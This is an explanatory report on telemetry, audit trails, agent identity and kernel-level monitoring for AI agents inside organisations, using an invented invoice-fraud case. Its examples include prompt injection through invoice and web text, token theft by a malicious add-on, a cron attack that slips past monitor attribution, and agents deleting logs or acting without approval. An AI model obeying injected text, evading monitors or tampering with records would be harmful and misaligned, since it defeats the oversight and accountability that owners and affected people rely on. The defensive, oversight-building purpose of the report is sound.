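# Telemetry, audit trails and trust scores for AI agents inside organisations

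## What a record of an agent's actions is for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Companies and public bodies now let these programs read documents, change records, spend money and run code, often under credentials that belong to an employee or a whole department. When something goes wrong, or when somebody asks, the organisation has to show what the agent did and who allowed it, usually to people who were not watching at the time. They may be engineers fixing a fault, security analysts who suspect a break-in, auditors or judges, and a record that satisfies one of them can be useless to another.

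### How the model, the harness and the tools pass work along

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside function, such as a database query, an email or a payment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, so one instruction from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

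An agent's final message is a poor guide to what it did. As Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the files it changed, yet each turn ends with a short message to the user. An investigator can't rely on the prompt as a complete transcript either. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, part of which is encrypted. Text that was in the prompt at the fifth step may be gone by the two-hundredth unless the harness saved a copy elsewhere.

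Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the harness also determines which credentials the agent holds, where a person can step in and what evidence remains afterwards. None of these are part of the model, so finding out what an agent did mostly means checking what its harness allowed and recorded.

### A payment that went wrong

In an invented case, a manufacturer runs an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads an emailed invoice for €18,400 from a packaging supplier. It looks the supplier up in the company's database, finds that the bank account on the invoice is new, and asks a second agent to check the bank details. The second agent replies that they are fine. The first agent asks a finance manager for approval, the manager clicks "approve", and the agent pays. Three weeks later the supplier, which has never held the account that received the payment, rings to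 ask where its money is.

The head of accounts payable is this agent's owner, the named person or team answerable for it throughout its life. The authoriser is the person or policy whose authority covers a particular action. For this payment, that could be the finance manager or a standing rule that lets the agent pay approved invoices under €20,000. The hand-over to the second agent extends the delegation chain, the sequence of grants of authority from a person to an agent and from that agent to others.

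An investigator would ask:

- **What triggered the payment?** It could have been the email, a scheduled run or an instruction from an employee.
- **What had the agent read by then?** This covers the invoice, any other text in the email, the supplier's database entry and the second agent's reply.
- **Which tools ran?** The investigator needs the inputs and results of each call, including the calls that failed and the ones the agent tried again.
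- **Whose authority applied?** The login on the payment may belong to someone who knew nothing about it.
- **Who approved, and what did that person see?** *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, counts the information shown to the approver as part of the evidence, along with the approver's identity, authority and decision.
- **What changed?** Money left the company. The agent may also have overwritten the supplier's bank details in the database, in which case next month's payment will go astray too.

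The facts so far have several possible explanations. A fraudster may have sent the invoice and included text addressed to the agent. The second agent may have checked the new account number against the invoice it came from, when it should have used the supplier's file. The manager may have approved a summary that left out the change of account. Or a thief may have taken the agent's credentials and made the payment without the agent. The bank statement would be the same in each case, but the remedy would differ.

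An agent's explanation of its actions is more output from the same model, so an investigator still has to check it against something else. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that the explanation, however confident, is worth very little in a dispute, because the other side will want to see who authorised the deal, within what limits, and what happened. Shi and DiFranzo also worry that one system may take the action, explain it and vouch for the result.

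### Why a script is easier to account for

A conventional payment script follows steps that were fixed before it runs. A programmer who has the input and the version of the code can usually work out what the script did, and can often rerun it to check.

An agent decides its steps as it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because a model's output is partly random and partly because its surroundings change. Agents may also start secondary tasks or create further agents without the operator seeing. Giving the same agent the same invoice a month later therefore proves little about what it did the first time. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a separate work from the one with nearly the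 same title, suggests a more limited replay that re-runs the policy checks, but not the model's reasoning, on the inputs the system recorded at the time. This works only to the extent that the recording was complete.

The steps also depend on text that the agent reads, some of which strangers wrote. A script that extracts the amount from an invoice ignores the rest of the email, but a language model processes all of it, so an attacker can plant instructions there, a technique known as prompt injection. The harm can even come before the model is involved. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, describe a controlled test by researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. While the prompt was still being prepared, commands in a malicious add-on for a coding agent fetched an access token and sent it to a destination the attacker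 controlled. The model then saw the add-on and refused to run it. A log of the model's inputs and outputs would have shown a correct refusal and no sign of the theft.

Levine and colleagues note that when an agent works with an engineer's access token, the receiving service may show that the token opened customer data but not whether the engineer or the agent made the request. As a safeguard, finance teams have long had different people enter a supplier, check its details and release the money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can bring all three steps under one identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, gains the agent's broad access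 and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every step.

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet settled how to tie an agent's action to a human authorisation so firmly that nobody could later deny the link. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for public comment on the question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

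### Telemetry, for the people who run the system

Telemetry is data that a running system emits about its own activity. Developers and operators use it to find out why a task failed, what it cost or which component was slow. Much of it comes as traces. A trace records one task as a set of linked, timed steps called spans. Handling the invoice would produce one trace, with one span each for the supplier lookup, the second agent's check and the payment. Each span would have a start time, an end time and a link to the step that caused it. There are common standards for the format.

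Engineers want detailed records, but they don't need complete ones. A fault that affects one invoice in fifty will turn up in a sample of traces, and they don't need traces from last year. Privacy is another reason to keep less. The system in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which runs agents for scientific computing, always collects usage and cost figures for each user. It keeps traces containing prompt text and tool inputs only for users who have opted in, and if it cannot read a user's setting, it assumes the user has refused. This respects users' privacy, but it means the trace store cannot be used to find out what an agent read while working for someone who declined.

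### The audit trail, for people outside

An audit trail is a set of records that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the operator can later establish what an agent did and on whose authority. The entry for a single agent action is called an action record. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* defines a log as whatever the software outputs, and an audit record as one with rules on how long to keep it, who may read it, how to protect it from change and who is responsible for it.

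In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write that an auditor must be able to determine what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant records contain, the auditor can find neither compliance nor a violation, however many events the system logged. Suppose the manufacturer requires a phone call to the supplier before any payment to a changed account. If the records have no place for that call, an auditor can't tell from them whether the company followed the rule.

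Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can show every prompt and tool name and still omit approvals and the caller's identity, and lack any protection against editing. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) similarly calls execution telemetry necessary but insufficient for accountability. The same data could serve both monitoring and accountability if someone decides in advance what each action record must hold. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for instance, proposes eight fields.

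Evidence should also be tamper-evident, which debugging data often doesn't need to be. This means that later changes to the record can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, gives the reason: "A log anyone can edit is not evidence." The agent itself may edit the log. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

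The other condition is completeness, which means that every action has a record. A file can pass every test for alteration and still lack the record of an important payment because the harness never logged it.

Even a complete and unaltered record usually comes from the organisation under investigation. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares it to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, as opposed to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. Anyone reading the logbook has to trust the crew, however scrupulous they are. The paper still gives the logbook a role, because only the logbook contains who authorised what and why.

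Not every outsider needs the whole file. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish five audiences, and in the invoice case their needs diverge quickly.

| Reader | What Shi and DiFranzo think they need | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full sequence of steps, errors, state of the environment | Why the second agent passed the new account |
| Operator | Current risk signals, status of escalations | Whether other payments are waiting to go to that account |
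| Auditor | Origins of data, permissions, policy versions, past decisions | Which payment rule was in force that day |
| User | Clear account of important actions and what can still be changed | Whether the bank can recall the money |
| Affected outsider | The action that involved them, the authority claimed, who is responsible, how to get it corrected | Why the supplier is unpaid, and whom to call |

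The last row is easy to forget. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. Even a complete record of the assistant's actions on the user's side would not have helped that customer.

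Public documentation shows the same neglect. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents on agent systems and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described how an affected person could contest it. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and a company may have controls that it does not publish, so the counts measure what outsiders can see, which is what matters to an unpaid supplier.

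### Detection signals, for the security team

A security team reads live signals to stop an attack in progress, so a timely hint is more useful to it than proof that arrives next week. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) splits an agent's loop into seven points, from forming a plan to sealing the record of the action. The critical point is when the tool call leaves the system. Software can block the call until then, but afterwards somebody has to undo its effects, and a bank transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to reverse.

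A single event is a weak signal. Levine and colleagues built one detection that fires when a session includes both a prompt that looks like an attempt to extract data and a tool result containing credentials or certain personal data. Even that combination gave responders only a possible path to investigate, because it did not show that any data had left. Levine and colleagues are equally cautious about departures from a baseline, which is a statistical description of an agent's usual behaviour. For example, a first payment to a new account is unusual for the invoice agent but innocent most of the time.

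Such signals usually end up in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, where a security team collects, correlates and searches logs centrally. An analyst could use it to view the invoice email alongside the agent's tool calls and the login to the payment system, even though three different products recorded them. The analyst can match the three records only if they share an identifier or at least have reliable timestamps.

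An organisation can also use the same history of behaviour to calculate a trust score, a number it updates as it observes the agent. A higher score means the organisation may give the agent more authority. The manufacturer might have a person approve every payment at first, then let the agent pay small invoices alone once its score is high enough. Security products more often report a risk level, a graded estimate of whether an identity is compromised or misbehaving, where higher is worse. Either measure can mislead if the record is incomplete. For example, if an agent's harness logs successful payments but drops rejected ones, the agent will look more reliable than it is.

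## Where agent activity can be captured

An investigator may find little in the logs of the application that carried out an action. Levine and colleagues at Datadog, drawing on the company's monitoring of its own agents, found that application logs could contain an agent's final call to a service without the prompt, retrieved content or tool result that led to it. In the invoice case, the payment system would have a record of the €18,400 transfer but not of the email.

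The missing pieces passed through other systems. The manufacturer, or a company that serves it, can make a record at six places between the email and the transfer.

| Place | What a record there can contain | What it lacks | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's interface | Prompts, replies, requests for tool calls | Whether a requested call ran | No |
| Harness | Prompts, tool calls, results, failures, approvals | What a program did after the agent started it | Often |
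| Tool gateway | The tool, its inputs and its result | The reason for the call, and calls that took another route | Only if it can administer the gateway |
| Identity provider | Logins and grants of access | What the agent did with the access | Only if it can administer the provider |
| Target application | The change that took effect, and the account that made it | What led to the change | Only through its permissions there |
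| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The purpose, and events on other computers | Only with administrator rights |

### From the model to the target application

The model's provider receives every prompt and returns every reply, so its records can show that the email was in the prompt and that the reply contained a payment request. The harness may block the request, and the provider learns the outcome only if the harness includes it in a later prompt.

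A company can keep its own copy of model traffic by sending it all through a gateway it controls, but some agents bypass the gateway. Levine and colleagues found agents that sent requests straight to OpenAI and other providers, and an inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed them. The gateway is also one more program that attackers can target. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which can serve as a gateway between applications and model providers.

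The harness is the only program that handles the prompt, the tool call and the result, along with any approvals and failed attempts. It is also the easiest place for the agent to interfere with the record. A coding agent that runs shell commands under the same account as its harness can usually edit or delete the harness's log files. Sending each event to a separate system as it happens protects the events already sent.

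The harness also cannot capture what happens inside each tool call. Zheng, Yu and colleagues point out in *AgentSight* (2025) that monitoring inside the application cannot follow an agent once it runs a shell command, because that command can start other programs. Some activity also happens before the first prompt. Datadog's researchers found that configuration files in a code project could make coding agents run the project's code before the developer had typed anything.

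A tool gateway sits between agents and their tools, forwards each call and can block it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. Since July 2026, MCP requests over the web must carry the method and the tool's name in their headers. Gateways can act on these headers without parsing the message, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers also reject any request whose headers and body disagree, so a client can't label a payment as a lookup. A gateway that logs only headers would still miss the payment's amount and bank account. Tools that run on the agent's own computer often exchange messages with the agent through a local pipe, and those calls never reach a network gateway.

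An identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, checks logins and issues access tokens. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension that became stable in 2026 lets an organisation use its identity provider to control centrally who can connect to which MCP servers. The provider's log might show that an invoice agent gained access to the payment system at 9 a.m. One token can cover hundreds of later calls, and the log would contain none of them. The log may also identify only the employee or department whose credentials the agent used, rather than the agent itself.

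The payment system's log is the best evidence that money moved, because it doesn't depend on the harness's reports. An agent with broad permissions can damage this record too, as in the agencies' hypothetical case of deleted firewall logs.

### A common format for traces

Records from these places can be linked only if they use the same names and share an identifier. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes telemetry standards, formed a group in April 2024 to write conventions for generative AI, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database vendor Greptime.

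The conventions define operations, each of which produces a span. A `chat` span covers one call to a model, `invoke_agent` covers giving an agent a task, and `execute_tool` covers running a tool. Every span has a kind, which is `CLIENT` if the request goes to another process, `INTERNAL` if the work stays in the same process, and `SERVER` for the receiving end of a request.

Each span also carries named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the names of the operation and the model provider on every `invoke_agent` span. The monitoring software infers the provider's name, which may be wrong because a request can pass through a proxy. The agent's name, identifier and version are required only when available, so a span can follow the conventions without naming the agent. Other attributes record the conversation's identifier, the number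 of tokens (the units of text a model processes), the model the harness requested and the model that replied. The two model names can differ because a general name may resolve to a specific dated version.

Greptime explains that the name of an `execute_tool` span must include the tool's name. The span contains the call's inputs and result only if the organisation's privacy policy permits it.

The invoice case could produce the following trace. The notes on the right are explanations and would not be in the data.

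```
invoke_agent accounts-payable (INTERNAL)
├── chat (CLIENT)                            asks for the supplier's entry
├── tools/call get_supplier (CLIENT)         request leaves the harness
│   └── tools/call get_supplier (SERVER)     supplier database answers
├── chat (CLIENT)                            asks for a check of the new account
├── invoke_agent bank-check (INTERNAL)       second agent starts
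│   └── chat (CLIENT)                        replies that the details are fine
├── chat (CLIENT)                            asks for approval
├── execute_tool request_approval (INTERNAL) manager clicks "approve"
├── chat (CLIENT)                            asks for the payment
├── tools/call create_payment (CLIENT)       request leaves the harness
│   └── tools/call create_payment (SERVER)   payment system sends the money
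└── chat (CLIENT)                            writes the closing message
```

The lines that begin `tools/call` are tool executions over MCP, which has its own span names. The second agent made one model call and no database lookup, so if its harness records tool calls properly, it approved the account without opening the supplier's file. An investigator could learn this from the shape of the tree, without reading the prompts.

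The manager's approval is harder to find in this tree because OpenTelemetry lists no operation for a person's decision. It appears as an ordinary tool call, and only because the harness's developers built it as one. The tree doesn't show what the manager saw.

### How the identifier travels

Every span in the tree contains the same trace identifier, its own identifier and its parent span's identifier. Within a program, the monitoring software keeps track of these identifiers. When the program sends a request to another program, it has to include them in a field called `traceparent`.

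Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives this example: `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`. The first two digits are the version of the format. The long string identifies the trace, and the shorter one the calling span. The final digits are flags, here indicating that the caller may have recorded the trace. The receiving program copies the trace identifier, creates a new identifier for its own span and records the caller's span as its parent.

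If any program along the way drops the field, the trace splits in two. Greptime says this was normal before the conventions covered MCP, when the agent and the tool's server produced separate traces with nothing connecting them.

A companion field called `baggage` can carry other values along the same path. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal from a Kubernetes group, would use it to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority. That would help an analyst find the right person, but it would be weak evidence, because any program that makes a request can write anything in both fields.

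### Why the prompts are usually missing

With default settings, the invoice trace would not contain the email text, account number or amount. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks prompts, outputs and standing instructions as "Opt-In", and warns that prompts and outputs are likely to include personal data. Descriptions of available tools are also optional because they can be very large.

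The privacy worry is realistic, since the traces that Levine and colleagues reviewed contained email addresses and other personal details in both prompts and replies. Volume is also a problem. They report that the average number of tokens per request more than doubled in a year for Datadog's median customer and quadrupled for customers at the 90th percentile. Standing instructions made up 69% of all input tokens, so a system that stores every prompt in full stores much of the same text repeatedly.

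An organisation that wants to keep the content can attach it to the span or store it separately, as Greptime explains. Attaching it is simple, but anyone who can open the trace can then read the text, and size limits apply. Separate storage can have its own access rules and retention period, with only a reference left on the span. The conventions recommend separate storage for production systems with a lot of telemetry or sensitive data. It also suits an audit trail better, because the organisation can delete old traces without losing the text it has to keep.

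Somebody has to make this choice before the incident. If the manufacturer kept the default, its trace would show that a payment tool ran and how long it took, but not whether the email contained instructions to the agent.

### A format that keeps changing

OpenTelemetry has not declared these conventions stable. They were labelled "Development" in May 2026, and Greptime found no public date for a stable version. The definitions have since moved to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, OpenTelemetry's notice on the old page. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, reports that the new repository uses the same label.

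Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. It also replaced the separate event for each chat message with a few attributes that hold the whole exchange. Under *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format until a user switches them over. A company with two monitoring products can therefore end up storing data in both formats.

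A security rule that filters on the old attribute will stop matching after the switch, with no error message. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a proposal for an AI module in the website-building system Drupal, would avoid this by sending both the old and new names until a later major version drops the old ones, though this would duplicate data. Kube Agentic Networking suggests translating the names on the way into storage. It has to handle rival schemes such as OpenInference, which is older than the official conventions.

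Greptime calls building on the conventions now "a reasonable bet", because the core concepts have settled even if the names may change. That seems fair for debugging, where few people need last year's traces. It is riskier for records that a company must keep for years, and each of those should at least include the version of the conventions it follows.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves out

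MCP's official toolkits for the main programming languages had close to half a billion downloads a month in mid-2026, so its logging rules affect a large share of agents. In September 2026, Duraphe argued in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, while praising its new central control over access. This is true of logging but only partly true of tracing, because the release of 28 July 2026 included a small tracing standard.

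That release reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for trace information and fixes the format of their values. Several toolkits already used these names. If other developers had chosen different ones, traces would have broken between products, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change. With the names fixed, one trace can follow a call from the agent through the MCP server to the systems the server contacts.

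However, the format applies to the fields only "when present", and no rule requires a client to send them or a server to pass them on. Version 2 of the Python toolkit passes on trace information automatically, according to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents. The Ruby toolkit delivers the fields unchanged, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, but developers must connect them to their own tracing software.

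The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that clients "log tool usage for audit purposes", but doesn't specify a format. The same page lists four duties for servers, which don't include logging.

MCP's logging feature was never an audit trail. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes it as a way for a server to send status messages to a client. The server may send them only if the client asks, and they must not contain personal information, which would exclude much of what an auditor needs. The July release deprecated the feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry or ordinary program output. The Python toolkit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, says the new release "does not replace it". The feature will keep working until at least July 2027.

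Clients usually state their name and version with each request, but the protocol doesn't verify these details, and *Overview* warns against using them for security decisions. The July release removed sessions. In earlier versions, a client's requests could share a session number, which the server could use to group them. Now a server has to use the optional trace fields or an identifier of its own to tell which calls belonged to the same task. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP, as Greptime described them in May, still included an attribute for the session number.

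### Watching from the operating system

Unlike the records described so far, those made by the operating system don't depend on the cooperation of other software, because no program can open a file, start another program or use the network without going through the operating system. On Linux, administrators usually use eBPF to attach small programs to events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each program for safety before running it, and the agent's own software needs no changes. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that these programs run separately from the process they monitor, which makes them harder for a compromised agent to tamper with.

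AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, captures activity at two points. One set of probes attaches to the encryption library the agent uses and copies prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. Another set records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. A filter in the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent or its descendant processes.

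Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three programming jobs. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later ran similar jobs with AgentSight and with their own system. The figures are the extra time each job took.

| Job | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues |
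|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These are averages of three runs in the first study and five in the second, and an agent may take a different number of steps each time. In one of Bao and colleagues' comparisons, a job finished 0.1% faster with monitoring than without, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured an overhead of 0.2–3.5% for a system that tracks only processes and files, not model traffic. Overhead of this size is acceptable on a developer's machine. None of these measurements covers a server that runs hundreds of agents.

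The approach also reduces privacy, because AgentSight and AgentLoupe read decrypted traffic and so collect the prompts that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. An organisation that turned off prompt capture for legal reasons would resume it by installing either tool.

### Matching events to a purpose

Kernel events don't show an agent's purpose. Zheng and colleagues write that a system-level monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. The number of events is also a problem, since a single task can produce hundreds.

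AgentSight links an event to a model's reply by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the event. In one test, a coding agent had to build a program whose instructions led it to a web page with hidden text. The text made the agent read the computer's file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model reviewed those and judged the actions inconsistent with the task.

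Bao and colleagues describe an attack that would defeat this method. An attacker persuades the agent to add an entry to cron, the Linux scheduler, and an hour later cron runs a script that gives the attacker remote control of the machine. By then the agent may have exited. The new process descends from cron and starts far outside the time window, so the two main clues, ancestry and timing, don't link it to the agent.

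AgentLoupe labels the data instead. The kernel numbers each new exchange with the model and links that number to the process that made the exchange. Any file the process writes receives the number, as does any program that later opens or runs the file. In a test of the cron attack, this connected the remote-control session to the request that had caused it. Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would have missed the attack, but they leave a side-by-side test to future work.

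Labels can also spread too far. If every program that touches a labelled file inherits the label, much of the computer's activity may soon be attributed to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping a pointer to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the links are wrong or missing. Agent-Warden allows some excess labelling by design. When a child process ends, its parent inherits the label even if no data passed between them. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden recovered a chain of events missing from the application's trace, but it does not infer what the agent was trying to do.

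Cui and colleagues also assume that the kernel is sound and that the agent has no kernel-level privileges. An agent with full administrator rights could switch the monitoring off. The bigger limit for the invoice agent is that the transfer happens on the bank's computers, so probes on the manufacturer's server could record the outgoing payment request but not the transfer itself. If the manufacturer rents the agent as a cloud service, the manufacturer has no kernel to attach the probes to.

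## Tying each action to an agent, an owner and an authoriser

Wherever the manufacturer records the €18,400 transfer, the entry will usually identify whoever made it by an account name. Depending on how the company set up its agent, the payment system might log either of these lines:

```
14:02:17  svc-finance  create_payment  EUR 18,400.00  OK
14:02:17  l.moreau     create_payment  EUR 18,400.00  OK
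```

`svc-finance` is a service account, which a department's software uses. If the agent, a nightly payment script and two administrators all have its password, any of them could have produced the log line. `l.moreau` is a clerk in accounts payable. Either the clerk or the agent using the clerk's login could have made the payment, because the payment system checked only that the login was valid.

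*Back to the Future*, a blog post by the US standards institute NIST based on public comments, reports that people now commonly give agents their own logins. Many agents instead use API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, and anyone who obtains a key can use it. Agents on an employee's laptop often run under the employee's account and can do whatever the employee can. NIST warns that this weakens non-repudiation, the ability to hold someone to an action they later deny.

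An agent also separates roles that used to coincide. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who requests a task, the program that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Security engineers call the resulting problem the confused deputy problem. If the clerk may not make payments but `svc-finance` may, the clerk can ask the agent to pay, the agent complies, and the payment system receives a request from an account authorised to make it.

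### The ownership record

An organisation can avoid much of this by giving each agent its own identity and keeping a register of who is responsible for it. The invoice agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator could settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | `ap-agent-01`, never reused | Which log lines belong to this agent |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Whom to call |
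| Purpose | Pay approved supplier invoices | Whether changing a supplier's bank details was part of the job |
| Permitted tools | Supplier lookup, approval request, payments under €20,000 | Whether the agent should have had access to the payment tool |
| Model and version | The exact dated version, and the version of the harness | Whether anything changed shortly before the incident |
| Dates | Created in March 2026, reviewed every six months, due to retire in March 2027 | Whether the agent should still have been running |

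The supplier in the invoice case rang three weeks after the payment. By then someone might have changed the model or removed a tool, so the register has to keep old versions of each entry.

SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, also proposes recording the hardware and software that the agent runs on. Its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends giving each agent a lasting identity, separate from permissions that expire with each task or session. An auditor could then track an agent by one identifier even as its permissions changed.

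Finding all the agents is harder. Microsoft previewed an identity service for agents in 2025, and when it expanded the preview, it said it had learned that few organisations knew how many agents they had. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such a service, but NIST also notes that agents on employees' own machines make a central register hard to maintain.

### Sponsors and the registry in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

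That service, Entra Agent ID, became generally available in 2026. An administrator or developer creates a blueprint, a template for agents of one kind, and then uses it to create an agent identity for each agent. An agent may also have a user account so that it can use services designed around human users.

Microsoft's term "owner" can mislead because it means a technical administrator who manages an agent's settings and credentials. The sponsor is the person answerable for the agent's purpose and for whether it should still exist. For the invoice agent, the head of accounts payable would be the sponsor and someone in IT might be the owner. Entra requires a sponsor for every new blueprint and agent identity, but an owner is optional.

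The requirement guarantees that an agent has a named sponsor, though not necessarily the right one. If a person creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra usually assigns that person, who may be a developer with no role in finance. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. With that many sponsors, perhaps none of them will expect to take the supplier's call.

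Sponsors can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can turn it back on. This seems a sensible division during an incident. The head of accounts payable could stop the payments at once without access to the agent's credentials.

Microsoft says automated workflows can notify managers and co-sponsors and transfer the sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. The agent then still has a named sponsor, but the new sponsor may never have heard of it. Microsoft has therefore been previewing policies that require sponsors to reconfirm their agents periodically, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an online tracker of the company's documentation. Another preview policy notifies owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An organisation that must be able to explain an agent's actions after the agent is deleted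 needs its own copy of the ownership record.

Microsoft has moved its agent registry from Entra to Agent 365. Entra's administration pages list only agents that have an Entra agent identity, whereas Microsoft says that Agent 365 lists all agents in the organisation, including those from other companies. Microsoft also describes a preview feature that imports agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Because of the move, some organisations had to register agents again. According to Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), the old programming interface would close on 15 June 2026, and agents not re-registered by then would stop working.

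This kind of register suits agents that last for months. But the invoice agent might start a new bank-check agent for every invoice and end it half a minute later, and Entra can't always register agents that quickly. Microsoft warns that creating an identity immediately after its blueprint can fail because the system can't yet find the blueprint, and advises developers to retry with increasing delays. Some non-Microsoft platforms are also limited to 250 identities per blueprint. It may be more practical to register the blueprint, with a sponsor, and record each short-lived agent in the trace with its own identifier and its parent's.

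### An agent that the log did not recognise

Even when an agent has its own identity, logs can record it as something else. Entra records agent activity under older categories, so an agent identity appears as a service principal (an identity for software) and an agent's user account appears as a user. Microsoft says the `agentType` field can be used to tell them apart.

The field failed in a scenario staged in May 2026, when the service was still in preview. Graeber published the raw logs in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. They recorded an agent adding a new password to a blueprint it didn't belong to. Anyone with that password could have signed in as the agents made from the blueprint. The audit log named the agent but marked it `notAgentic`, and the field for the agent's own blueprint was empty. Only the sign-in log identified it as an agent.

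The audit entry had no field linking it directly to the request that triggered it. Graeber had to match the two by the agent's ID and the time, but the audit entry's timestamp was almost a minute later than the request's. In a busy system, several requests from the same agent could fall within that minute.

Microsoft may have corrected the field since the preview. However, it also writes in its FAQ that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, and tells administrators to look up each ID. An organisation that relies on the field should test it with one of its own agents.

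### The invoice, token by token

The register connects an agent to an owner, but the authority for an action may come from someone else. Suppose the clerk signed in and asked the agent to process the day's invoices. Most identity providers would pass the clerk's authority to the agent using OAuth, a standard that lets a program use another service on a person's behalf without the person's password. The program presents an access token, typically a signed statement of who may do what, where and until when. An extension called token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for a narrower one.

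1. The clerk signs in, and the identity provider issues a token for the agent's application. The clerk is its subject, the person whose authority it represents.
2. The agent sends this token to the identity provider with a credential of its own. It asks for a token that works only at the payment system and only for creating payments. The provider checks that this agent may act for this clerk and issues the new token, with the clerk as subject and the agent as actor.
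3. The agent needs the new bank account checked, so it obtains another token that permits only supplier lookups and passes it to the bank-check agent. The bank-check agent exchanges it for one that the supplier database will accept.
4. After the finance manager clicks "approve", the first agent sends its payment token to the payment system.

The payment token might contain the following fields, with the expiry time and signature left out.

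```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "l.moreau",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": { "sub": "ap-agent-01" }
}
```

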